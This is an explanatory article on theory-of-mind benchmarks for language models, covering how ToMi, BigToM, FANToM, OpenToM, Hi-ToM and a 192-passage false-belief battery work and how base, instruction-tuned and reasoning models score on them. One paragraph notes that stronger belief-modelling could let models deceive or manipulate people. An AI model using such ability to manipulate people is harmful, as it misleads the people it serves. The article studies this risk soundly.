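# Theory-of-mind benchmark scores of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained language models

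## What do theory-of-mind benchmarks test, and which kinds of model are compared?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Developmental psychologists have tested children for it since the early 1980s. More recently, computer scientists have adapted these tests into benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each benchmark is a fixed set of stories or conversations with questions and an answer key.

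Most of these benchmarks descend from the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the ball? She did not see it move, so she will look in the basket. A question like this, about a character who missed a change and so believes something untrue, is called a false-belief question.

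A model can answer the false-belief question correctly without tracking what Sally believes. It would pass if it always named the first container in the story, or if it failed to register that the ball moved at all. A true-belief question is therefore needed as a control. In this version Sally stays and watches Anne move the ball, so the right answer is the box. Only a model whose answer depends on what Sally saw will get both versions right. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) credits a model with a false-belief item only if it also answers the true-belief version correctly.

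The control also reveals habits that models pick up from ordinary language. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), stating the belief explicitly ("she thinks the ball is in the...") rather than leaving it implicit helps models on false-belief items and hurts them on true-belief items. A plausible reason is that people tend to say someone "thinks" something when they doubt it or know it to be wrong, so the verb hints at a false belief. On a benchmark with only false-belief items, the gain from this hint would look like theory-of-mind skill.

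### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. During this training, called pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text, and at each step the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Because a base model continues the text it is given, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam problems.

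Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually first produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the base model on example requests paired with good answers. They then use preference tuning, training the model on judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known preference-tuning method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the judgements to train a second model that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without using a scoring model.

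Some instruction-tuned models have been fine-tuned to follow instructions but not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One example is text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave a false-belief test in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* They excluded models trained with RLHF because human feedback arguably adds a training signal beyond the statistics of text.

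A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers. The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the chains of thought that ended in right answers more probable. Because a program must be able to check the answers, most of the training material is mathematics and code. Any model can write a chain of thought when prompted, but a reasoning model's training has shaped what the chain contains and how long it runs.

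To isolate the effect of a training stage, researchers compare models that differ in as little else as possible. For reasoning training, they use matched pairs of a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same family, tested on the same items. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tests two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without a chain of thought. GPT-4o and o3 may differ in more than reasoning training, and OpenAI has not published enough about either to rule that out. The Qwen3 comparison is cleaner because both modes share the same weights, but turning off the chain of thought does not undo the reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of writing a chain of thought, not how reinforcement learning changed the model.

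Deceiving or manipulating someone requires a model of what that person believes, so it is useful to know which training stage produces this ability. He, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in *HI-TOM* that models with a stronger theory of mind may become better at producing misinformation and manipulating people, and Gong and colleagues list deceptive manipulation among the risks. A tutor needs the same ability to see what a pupil has misunderstood. If the ability comes from pretraining, every sufficiently capable model will have it, whatever its developer intends. If it comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, it is a by-product of training aimed at something else. If it requires training on theory-of-mind tasks, a developer can decide whether to provide it. He, Wu and colleagues left the effect of RLHF for future work.

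### Five benchmarks in detail

Benchmarks differ in how many mental states their questions nest, a number called the question's order. "Where does Anne think the ball is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" is second order. A question about where the ball really is has order zero.

ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released in 2019, is the most direct descendant of the Sally-Anne task. A program generates about a thousand very short stories from templates, each with six questions. The questions cover where the object is now, where it was at the start, and first-order and second-order beliefs. The score is the share of questions answered correctly. The right answer is always one of the two containers in the story, so guessing between them gives 50%. Gandhi and colleagues criticise the stories for leaving it unclear who perceived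 what, and for lacking control conditions.

They built BigToM to repair those faults. Its starting point is a causal template with slots for a person's desire, percept, belief and action, and for an event that changes the situation. GPT-4 filled the slots 200 times, and each filled template yields 25 test conditions, 5,000 items in all. In one story Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One added sentence settles whether Noor sees the swap. The main questions come in three forms:

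- Forward belief: given what Noor saw, what does she believe is in the pitcher?
- Forward action: given what she saw, what will she do? The model has to infer the belief on the way.
- Backward belief: given what she did, what must she have believed?

All BigToM questions are first order with two options, so chance is 50%. Under the stricter rule, a model must answer both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly. Guessing independently on each then gives 25%, and always picking the original state of affairs gives zero. People also find backward belief hard, scoring 82% on its true-belief items and 72% on its false-belief items. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to real uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. A model that scores 75% on backward belief is therefore close to human level, whereas 75% would be poor on a Sally-Anne story.

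FANToM replaces stories with conversations. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, had an earlier OpenAI model write 256 of them, all small talk among characters who leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes for coffee, and while she is away the others discuss Linda's dog, a golden retriever. What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The right answer is that she does not know. The dataset has about 10,000 questions, of first and second order, and for each piece of information that someone missed there are six types:

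- the belief question, answered in free form;
- the belief question with two options, one of them the view of somebody who heard everything;
- a request to list every character who could answer the factual question (what breed is the dog?);
- a request to list every character who knows a stated fact (the dog is a golden retriever);
- a yes-or-no version of each list question, put for every character in turn.

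Random guessing would score 50% on the two-option and yes-or-no questions. The list questions give no partial credit. A free-form answer is marked correct if its meaning, as measured by a separate language model, is closer to the answer from Kailey's point of view than to the answer from an all-knowing point of view.

All six types depend on who was present when the information came up, so a model that had worked this out should get all of them right. The strict scores test this. "All\*" counts a set as correct only if the model answers all six types correctly for the same piece of information, while "All" drops the free-form question and requires the other five. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of five types, with independent errors, would have an All score of 59%. With four characters, there are 17 independent binary choices to get right, so a model that guessed would have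 about one chance in 131,000. A model also fails if it picks the right belief for Kailey but then lists Kailey among those who know the breed, which Kim and colleagues call illusory theory of mind.

The human All score is 87.5%, or 28 sets out of 32, from eleven student volunteers. The students answered only the two-option belief question and the two list questions, because Kim and colleagues thought the yes-or-no questions would be redundant for them. Models must answer those correctly too, so the published gap between people and models on this score is somewhat wider than it would be if both had taken the same test. With human performance this high, though, the difference can hardly be large.

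*OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses stories whose characters have personalities and motives. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted most of the 696 stories, GPT-4-Turbo drafted the 100 extra-long ones, and human annotators revised the drafts. In a typical story, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy wrongly thinks he hates it and moves it into her own backpack to be considerate. Sam sees her do it, but she does not know that he saw. Each story has 23 first- and second-order questions. Some are about location, either coarse (whether Sam thinks the duck is still where it was) or fine (exactly where he thinks it is). Others require further inference. For example, to judge whether the duck is now harder for Sam to get at, a model needs to know that it is rude to rummage in another person's backpack. The last group concerns Sam's attitude to what Amy did. Sam knows that he likes the duck and that Amy moved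 it, but he does not know that she meant to be kind, so a model will answer wrongly if it lets her intention affect its judgment of his attitude.

The answers fall into two or three classes of unequal size, so Xu and colleagues score with macro-averaged F1 instead of accuracy. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that answer that were correct with the share of the true cases that the model found. Macro-averaging gives every class equal weight, which lowers the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. On the attitude questions, such a model scores 0.17, against 0.33 for random guessing. Random guessing scores just under 0.5 on coarse location. The human figures are 0.99 for location, 0.86 for attitude, and 0.86 and 0.77 for the first-order and second-order multi-step questions. These figures measure how well three annotators agreed on a sample of 100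 stories, not how well they matched the answer key.

Hi-ToM, by He and colleagues, tests the most deeply nested beliefs. A program generates stories of one to three chapters, in each of which five characters enter a room, move an object or leave it in place, and exit one after another. Each story is followed by five questions, from order zero to order four, and the last has the form "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?" In half of the stories, characters in at least one chapter also make deceptive claims, either publicly or privately to each other. Each question has 15 options, which puts chance at about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. He and colleagues report no human score, which is a gap because people also find fourth-order questions hard. Standard accuracy scores each question separately. Joint accuracy counts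 a question as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly, which limits credit for lucky guesses.

### Five more tests, and scoring without generated text

*ToMBench* (2024) tests a broad range of abilities but not in depth, and Gong and colleagues class its questions as first order. It sorts its multiple-choice items into eight tasks familiar from psychology and, separately, into 31 abilities, covering emotions, desires, intentions and knowledge as well as beliefs. To offset any bias toward option A, it shuffles the options five times and takes the model's most frequent choice, except for the GPT-4 models, whose answers hardly changed with the order.

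*ToMATO* (2025) uses conversations between two copies of a Llama 3 model playing characters with assigned personalities. The models also write out the characters' private thoughts, and the questions are about the mental states those thoughts express. Each question has four options, so chance is 25%, and the questions go up to second order. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan, who runs a restaurant, about what is bothering him, and the question is how Liam feels as he says it. Such items are less clear-cut than "Where is the ball?", because Liam could feel worried or frustrated, and the answer marked correct depends on what the model playing him wrote.

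*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) presents ExploreToM, a program that uses a search algorithm to look for stories that models get wrong. The stories are therefore hard by design, and because the program can generate an unlimited number of them, they can also be used as training data. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) test models on more than text. Their questions are about a person's activity in a household, and a model has to infer the person's mental states from several kinds of data together or from one kind alone.

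Trott and colleagues' test is the smallest of these and the most tightly controlled. It has 12 short passages, each written in 16 versions (192 in total) that cover every combination of four two-way choices. The main choice is whether the character knows that the object has moved. In one passage, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean watches her move it before he goes to the kitchen in the true-belief version, but leaves before she moves it in the false-belief version. The other three choices are whether the final sentence states the belief or only implies it, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. Because the order of mention is balanced and each location occurs exactly twice, strategies such as "name the place mentioned last" give no advantage over the whole set.

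This battery suits base models, because it needs no instruction and no generated answer. The passage breaks off at "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the researcher reads off the probability that the model assigns to each continuation. This is log-probability scoring: the model's answer is whichever completion it gives the higher probability. Trott and colleagues compute

log-odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location).

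Positive log-odds are correct on a false-belief passage and negative log-odds on a true-belief passage. If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.20, the log-odds are log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the answer counts as "box". If a location spans several tokens, their log-probabilities are added. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to 41 models with public weights in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, including base and instruction-tuned versions from the same families. The method scores both kinds in the same way, but the models produce no chain of thought, so it cannot show how a reasoning model performs with one.

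The usual human benchmark for the battery is 82.7%. For this figure, Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of the 1,156 people recruited online for failing at least one check on where the object had been at the start or the end. Accuracy falls to 73.1% if those people are kept in and only answers that named neither location are removed. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of an attentive reader's accuracy, since most of the wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests that the person had not read the passage.

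| Benchmark | Where the text comes from | Highest order | Chance level | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Templates | 2 | 50% | Accuracy |
| BigToM | GPT-4, filling a causal template | 1 | 50%; 25% for a true- and false-belief pair | Accuracy; false belief counts only with true belief |
| FANToM | Model-written conversations | 2 | 50% on binary questions; near zero on All | Accuracy or F1 by type; All and All\* by set |
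| OpenToM | Model-written stories, revised by people | 2 | F1 of about 0.5 (coarse location) or 0.33 (attitude) | Macro-averaged F1 |
| Hi-ToM | Templates | 4 | 6.7% | Standard and joint accuracy |
| ToMBench | Items grouped by psychological task | 1 | 25% with four options | Accuracy |
| ToMATO | Conversations between role-playing models | 2 | 25% | Accuracy |
| 192-passage battery | Researchers | 1 | 50% | Log-probability |

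### A Hi-ToM story worked through

Gong and colleagues print a one-chapter Hi-ToM story about a green pepper. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander enter a bathroom, where the pepper is in a blue suitcase. They then act and leave in turn:

| Leaves | Does first | Pepper's place on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | moves the pepper to the blue bottle | blue bottle |
| Jacob | nothing, for one minute | blue bottle |
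| Lily | moves the pepper to the green pantry | green pantry |
| Lucas | nothing, for one minute | green pantry |
| Alexander | moves the pepper back to the blue suitcase | blue suitcase |

At the end, all five enter a waiting room, and nobody says anything. The printed question is only about where the pepper really is. The belief questions use the benchmark's standard wording, and their answers follow from the assumptions attached to every Hi-ToM story, mainly that a character witnesses everything that happens in a room until leaving it.

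Where is the pepper really? Alexander made the last move, so it is in the blue suitcase.

The question is where Sophia thinks the object is. She put it in the blue bottle and went out. It was then moved twice in her absence, so she has the false belief that it is still in the blue bottle.

Lily also has a false belief about where the object is. She saw Sophia move it, then moved it herself and left. She missed only Alexander's move, so she thinks the object is in the green pantry.

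In one example, Lily puts the pepper in the green pantry and leaves. Alexander, who saw her do both, then moves it to the blue suitcase. Where does Alexander think Lily thinks the pepper is? The answer is the green pantry, because he knows she didn't see him move it. A careless solver will answer the blue suitcase, where Alexander knows the pepper is. The question is second order because it is about Alexander's true belief about Lily's false belief.

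In a chapter without conversation, the same rule works for questions at any depth of nesting. The answer is where the pepper was when the first of the characters named in the question left. For example, the answer to "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" is the blue bottle, because Jacob left first of the four and the pepper was there when he did. A solver who has spotted this rule can answer without representing what each character thinks about the others' beliefs.

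This shortcut fails when a story includes deceptive claims. Under the benchmark's assumptions, characters trust a speaker who left the room after they did, and speakers' own beliefs are unaffected by what they say. Suppose that in the waiting room Alexander publicly claimed that the pepper was in the red bottle. The other four all left before him, so they would believe it, while Alexander would still believe the pepper was in the blue suitcase. If Sophia, who left first, made the same claim, she would convince nobody.

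The test is easier to guess than its 15 answer options suggest. Only three of the 15 containers appear in the pepper story, so a model that guesses among those three will be right a third of the time, though longer stories name more containers. A model can also solve the first-order question and repeat its answer at every higher order. He and colleagues found that the first-order answer is also correct for 30.9% of second-order questions, 20.9% of third-order questions and 22.2% of fourth-order questions. A model that cannot track nested beliefs could reach those scores, so a fourth-order score in the twenties is not evidence of fourth-order reasoning, even though it is three times the nominal chance level.

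## Do instruction-tuned models score higher than their base models?

Instruction-tuned models usually score higher than their base models, but part of the difference comes from how researchers ask the questions. Given "Where will Sally look for the ball?", a base model may write another question instead of "in the basket" and be marked wrong. The same model might give "basket" a high probability after "Sally will look for the ball in the". A question-and-answer test therefore measures familiarity with the format as well as knowledge of what Sally believes.

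*The Grounding Gap* (2026) shows how large this problem can be on a task unrelated to theory of mind. Models had to list four properties of a concept, and more than half of the base models' output was not such a list. The base models could follow the task when the prompt included three examples, but the examples also influenced the content of their answers. When two of the examples emphasised one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards that kind by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for the instruction-tuned models. On a theory-of-mind test, examples that all featured a false belief could likewise teach a base model to name the object's first location.

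Log-probability scoring avoids both problems, because neither model has to produce an answer and the prompt needs no examples. But the prompt is a passage that stops mid-sentence, unlike the text the instruction-tuned model was trained on, which consisted of requests and replies in a chat template that marks where each turn begins. Base models thus tend to score below their ability on question formats, and instruction-tuned models may do so on completion formats.

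### Early claims about instruction tuning and human feedback

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. The tests were first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories, stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, and a test of mental states nested up to five levels deep. Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while several of the larger instruction-tuned models did and GPT-4 scored far above it. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning might strengthen a model's ability to take another perspective because it rewards behaviour similar to human communication, which is cooperative and requires people to adjust to what the other person knows.

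The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because most of the models had no counterpart in the other group. LLaMA and BLOOM appeared only as base models, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 only in tuned form. Falcon 7B was the one model tested in both forms with the same size and pretraining, and its tuned version failed every second-order question. The prompts also differed. Base models received sentences to complete. When the next question was "Why?", they received the correct answer to explain, whereas instruction-tuned models had to explain their own answers. These adjustments favoured the base models, most of which beat the children on first-order stories. The children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on these stories, probably because they had to type both an answer and an explanation.

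Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, looked specifically at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave four OpenAI models 16 short scenarios, 20 times each. One model, text-davinci-002, had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The table shows accuracy on a plain question and on a prompt with two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. People scored 87%. The plain-question figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published gains.

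| Model | RLHF | Plain question | Examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | No | 68% | No improvement |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 79% | 100% |

On plain questions, the model without RLHF beat two of the three models with it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst, mainly because it often replied that the scenario did not contain enough information, which counted as an error. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the models to use the examples. That is possible, but only one model lacked RLHF, and GPT-4 differs from it in many other ways. All four models had some form of instruction tuning, so the experiment provides no evidence about base models.

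### Two studies of the same 192 passages

The 192-passage battery allows a fairer comparison because every model gets the same text. In 2026, Trott and colleagues applied it to 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, 21 of them instruction-tuned. For each model, they tested whether the log-odds shifted towards the new location when the character had seen the object move. After correcting for the number of tests, they found this shift in 14 of the 41 models.

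That criterion is lenient, because a model whose log-odds fell from 3 to 1 would meet it while still naming the old location every time. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models were versions of OLMo 2 13B, including the base version, and they reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict a model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its amount of training text and whether it was instruction-tuned. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4%, and the overall average implies about 53% for the base models. Some of that six-point gap may come from Pythia, an older family that contains only base models. But the regression doesn't rule out an effect of instruction tuning, because with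 only 41 averages it could easily miss a real gain of three or four points.

Plain completion might also have lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores. Trott and colleagues therefore retested all 21 using each model's own chat template and turning the last sentence into a question, such as "Where does David think the wine is?" They started the model's reply ("David thinks the wine is in the") and again compared the probabilities of the two locations. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain, and the best models did not improve. The effect of the format is far too small to explain why instruction-tuned models score below people.

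Instruction tuning does not guarantee higher scores in larger models either. Trott and colleagues separately tested seven larger models, four of them instruction-tuned. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct scored lowest, at 57.8%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored highest, at 73.4%.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn used the same passages in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* and found a reliable gain from instruction tuning. They tested base and post-trained versions of 17 models, mostly from newer families such as Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Their regression predicts individual answers rather than each model's average. In it, instruction tuning raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 to 0.57. Log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, so an increase of 0.33 would raise a 60% probability to about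 68%.

For reasoning models the coefficient is 0.74, which would raise a score of 60% to 76%, but the interval is wide, from 0.10 to 1.39. Only four models, two from Qwen 3 and two from OLMo 3, had a reasoning version. Log-probability scoring doesn't let a model write a chain of thought before it answers, so the coefficient measures how reasoning training changed the model's immediate answer.

The regression lets the effect of training differ between true-belief and false-belief passages, and between explicit wording ("Sean thinks the book is in the") and implicit wording ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Statistical software usually fits such a model with one combination of belief type and wording as the reference, here explicit false-belief passages. The main coefficient for instruction tuning then applies only to that combination.

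The other coefficients fit this reading. Implicit wording has a coefficient of −1.11, with an adjustment of +2.07 for true-belief passages. Its effect is therefore −1.11 on false-belief passages and +0.96 on true-belief ones, which matches the reported finding that implicit wording hurts on the former and helps on the latter. The 0.33 is probably the gain on explicit false-belief passages, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe it as an overall improvement.

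This accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies. Trott and colleagues averaged over all four combinations, so a gain on false-belief passages could disappear if accuracy on true-belief passages stayed flat or fell. Their regression also adjusts for model size and training text but not for model family. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give each family its own baseline in their regression, which brings the comparison closer to one between a base model and its own tuned version.

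The samples also differ, and "instruction-tuned" covers several training methods. The Llama 3 models went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, K2-V2 through supervised fine-tuning only, and OLMo 2 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR.

The interval around 0.33 may also be too narrow. The 192 passages come from only 12 scenarios, and a model that misreads one scenario will tend to fail several of its versions. The regression has no term for the scenario, so it treats these answers as independent. Since the interval starts at 0.07, a modest correction could extend it below zero.

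A gain of 0.33 in log-odds would take a model from 53% to 61%, an increase of eight points, which is close to the raw six-point gap between base and instruction-tuned models in the 41-model sample. Both studies found that model size matters more than instruction tuning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.05 in log-odds per billion parameters, so instruction tuning raises scores about as much as seven billion additional parameters.

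### How the word "thinks" shifts the answers

Explicit wording raises base models' accuracy on false-belief passages but lowers it on true-belief passages, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues call a cross-over effect. The coefficients imply that a base model that gets 80% of explicit false-belief passages right would get only 57% of the implicit ones right. If it gets 50% of explicit true-belief passages right, it would get 72% of the implicit ones right. In both cases, the word "thinks" makes the model more likely to choose the old location.

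People show the same bias, so the bias alone does not prove that models lack theory of mind. Trott and colleagues found that its size in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. The effect of the character's actual knowledge was much larger in people than in any model. Models thus seem to have learned what "thinks" usually implies about as well as people have, but to make less use of the rest of the story. Trott and colleagues found a stronger bias in larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change with size, though the larger models in their sample did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones.

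Instruction tuning softens the effect. On false-belief passages it shrinks the penalty for implicit wording by 0.37, from 1.11 to 0.74. Reasoning training adds 1.09 to the penalty and brings it to 2.20. It also has a coefficient of −0.93 for true-belief passages, relative to its effect on false-belief ones. If explicit false-belief passages are the reference, the sums are as follows:

| Passages | Instruction-tuned against base | Reasoning against base |
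|---|---|---|
| False belief, explicit | +0.33 | +0.74 |
| False belief, implicit | +0.70 | −0.35 |
| True belief, explicit | Not reported | −0.19 |

Reasoning-trained models would therefore score much higher than their base versions on a benchmark of explicit false-belief questions, but slightly lower on implicit ones. The OLMo 2 models already show the pattern at the end of pretraining, so it does not originate in post-training.

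These results only partly support the hypothesis about cooperative communication that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested. If instruction tuning improved perspective-taking in general, accuracy should rise whether or not the character saw the move, but the clearest gains are on false-belief passages, where the character did not see it.

### Results on other benchmarks

Few researchers have published scores for both a base model and its instruction-tuned version on ToMi, BigToM, FANToM, OpenToM or Hi-ToM. *TimeToM* (2024), a prompting study, is typical in reporting ToMi and BigToM results for two Llama 2 chat models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but not for the Llama 2 base models, whose weights were also public. Such comparisons are rare partly because FANToM's free-form and list questions require generated text, which puts base models at a disadvantage.

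*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) makes the broadest comparison, scoring 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets, including BigToM, OpenToM and the first-order false-belief questions from ToMi. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each answer option's log-probability over its tokens so that long options would not score lower just because of their length.

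Fine-tuned models scored higher than base models by 0.11, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. If this is a change in log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, it would raise a score of 60% to just under 63%. The difference between models of up to 8 billion parameters and models of up to 32 billion was more than twice as large, at 0.26. The 0.11 estimate pools theory-of-mind tasks with 16 datasets on irony, implied meaning and similar uses of language, so the gain on theory of mind alone could be larger or smaller.

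*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compares five base models with their post-trained versions and reports both gains and losses in score. Each item offers options A and B. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter, divided by the total probability for both letters, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average score before and after post-training on three kinds of item.

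| Model | Reading comprehension | Unaware character | Deceived character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

Comprehension improved in all five pairs, and understanding of hints and irony improved in all but Llama 2. Scores on questions about deceived characters fell in all five. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that better language comprehension does not necessarily bring better theory of mind. This is reasonable, but the lower scores need not mean that post-training damaged the ability to track beliefs.

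The test items suggest another explanation. In one, a shopper puts a jar of peanut butter in her cart, unaware that it has been recalled over a dangerous allergen. The correct prediction is that she will pay for it, and the wrong one is that she will report the recall to the manager. In another, a customer buys herbal tea whose maker has concealed a toxic ingredient. The correct prediction is that the customer will drink it, and the wrong one is that the customer will return it and report the company. In both items, the wrong answer is the responsible thing to do. Post-training teaches models to recommend responsible behaviour, and a model that also predicts such behaviour will score lower, even if it correctly infers that the character is unaware of the danger.

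The scoring can exaggerate such a shift. If two models choose the wrong letter on every item, but one gives the correct letter a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.2, their average scores are 0.4 and 0.2 even though both have an accuracy of zero. If post-training makes a model more confident in answers it already got wrong, its score falls but its accuracy doesn't change. The tuned models also answered without their chat templates.

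### Second-order questions

The largest difference between a base model and its tuned version appears on second-order questions. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used very short texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue while Anna knows it is red. The text stops at "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue. The two colours appear in random order, so a model that always named the last colour would be right only half the time.

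Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Their errors were systematic. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9% of items correctly because it kept giving the cup's real colour, while its instruction-tuned version answered 94% correctly. Instruction-tuned models below about 7 billion parameters also failed, but the largest made no errors.

Steele and colleagues repeated the test with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88% on the first version, dropped to between 57% and 65%. Its accuracy now depended heavily on the order in which the story mentioned the two locations, which suggests that it was answering by position.

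The jump from 9% to 94% probably reflects a change of format as well as training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores near chance on second-order questions in plain completion and reaches ceiling only in chat format. If so, tuning by itself removed the strong tendency to answer with the real colour, and the chat format accounted for much of the remaining improvement.

Further tests show that the base models failed at least partly because the prompt did not bring out an ability they have. Ordinary examples did not help much. With them, base Qwen2.5 scored 11% at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 14 billion. But when Steele and colleagues added a scaffold that led the model first through Ben's belief and then through Anna's view of it, the two base models scored 99% and 100%. This version of the scaffold stated no rule for choosing the answer.

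However, the scaffold may do more than bring out an existing ability. These texts state Ben's belief outright, and Anna is always right about what Ben thinks, so a model that has just restated Ben's belief only needs to repeat the colour. A harder test would use stories in which Anna is wrong about what Ben thinks, so that the two steps have different answers.

The evidence for elicitation is stronger for first-order questions, where instruction tuning seems to have made an ability from pretraining easier to use. When asked either what a character believes or what is true, base models often named the colour mentioned last. Giving them four examples, worded so that copying their pattern would not work, raised accuracy to between 95% and 100% in models with at least 7 billion parameters. The same method failed at 3 billion parameters, where the model learned to answer by sentence order instead.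 Steele and colleagues also found that the part of the model's internal state that encodes the believed colour differed between the base and tuned versions about as much as it did between repeated measurements of one model.

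## At which stage of training do the scores change?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version leaves out the stages between them. Researchers have now used the 192-passage battery to test OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at every stage of training. Its larger models start to score above chance during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO then raise false-belief accuracy, with the smallest gain in the largest model, while true-belief accuracy mostly stays flat and sometimes falls. The researchers do not attribute any gain to the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

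### Why this requires open checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints from one run to see when a score changes while the architecture stays the same.

Few developers release their checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which examines the order in which skills emerge, used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, two models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia, which was built for this kind of research. OpenAI offers GPT-4o only as a finished product, so outsiders cannot test what it could do before preference tuning. Meta publishes Llama 3 in base and tuned form, which lets outsiders compare the two, but it does not publish the pretraining text, so nobody outside Meta can check whether that text included the test.

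### Accuracy during pretraining

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested three OLMo 2 and four Pythia models on the battery at checkpoints throughout pretraining. The table shows accuracy averaged over those checkpoints and leaves out the tiny Pythia 14M.

| Model | Tokens seen by the end | False belief | True belief |
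|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 48.5% | 64.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 45.1% | 61.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 46.8% | 53.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 299 billion | 34.3% | 64.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 299 billion | 39.5% | 58.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 299 billion | 49.1% | 52.7% |

These scores are means over pretraining checkpoints, not final scores. The checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, with many early and few late, so the means give a lot of weight to a period when the models had learned little.

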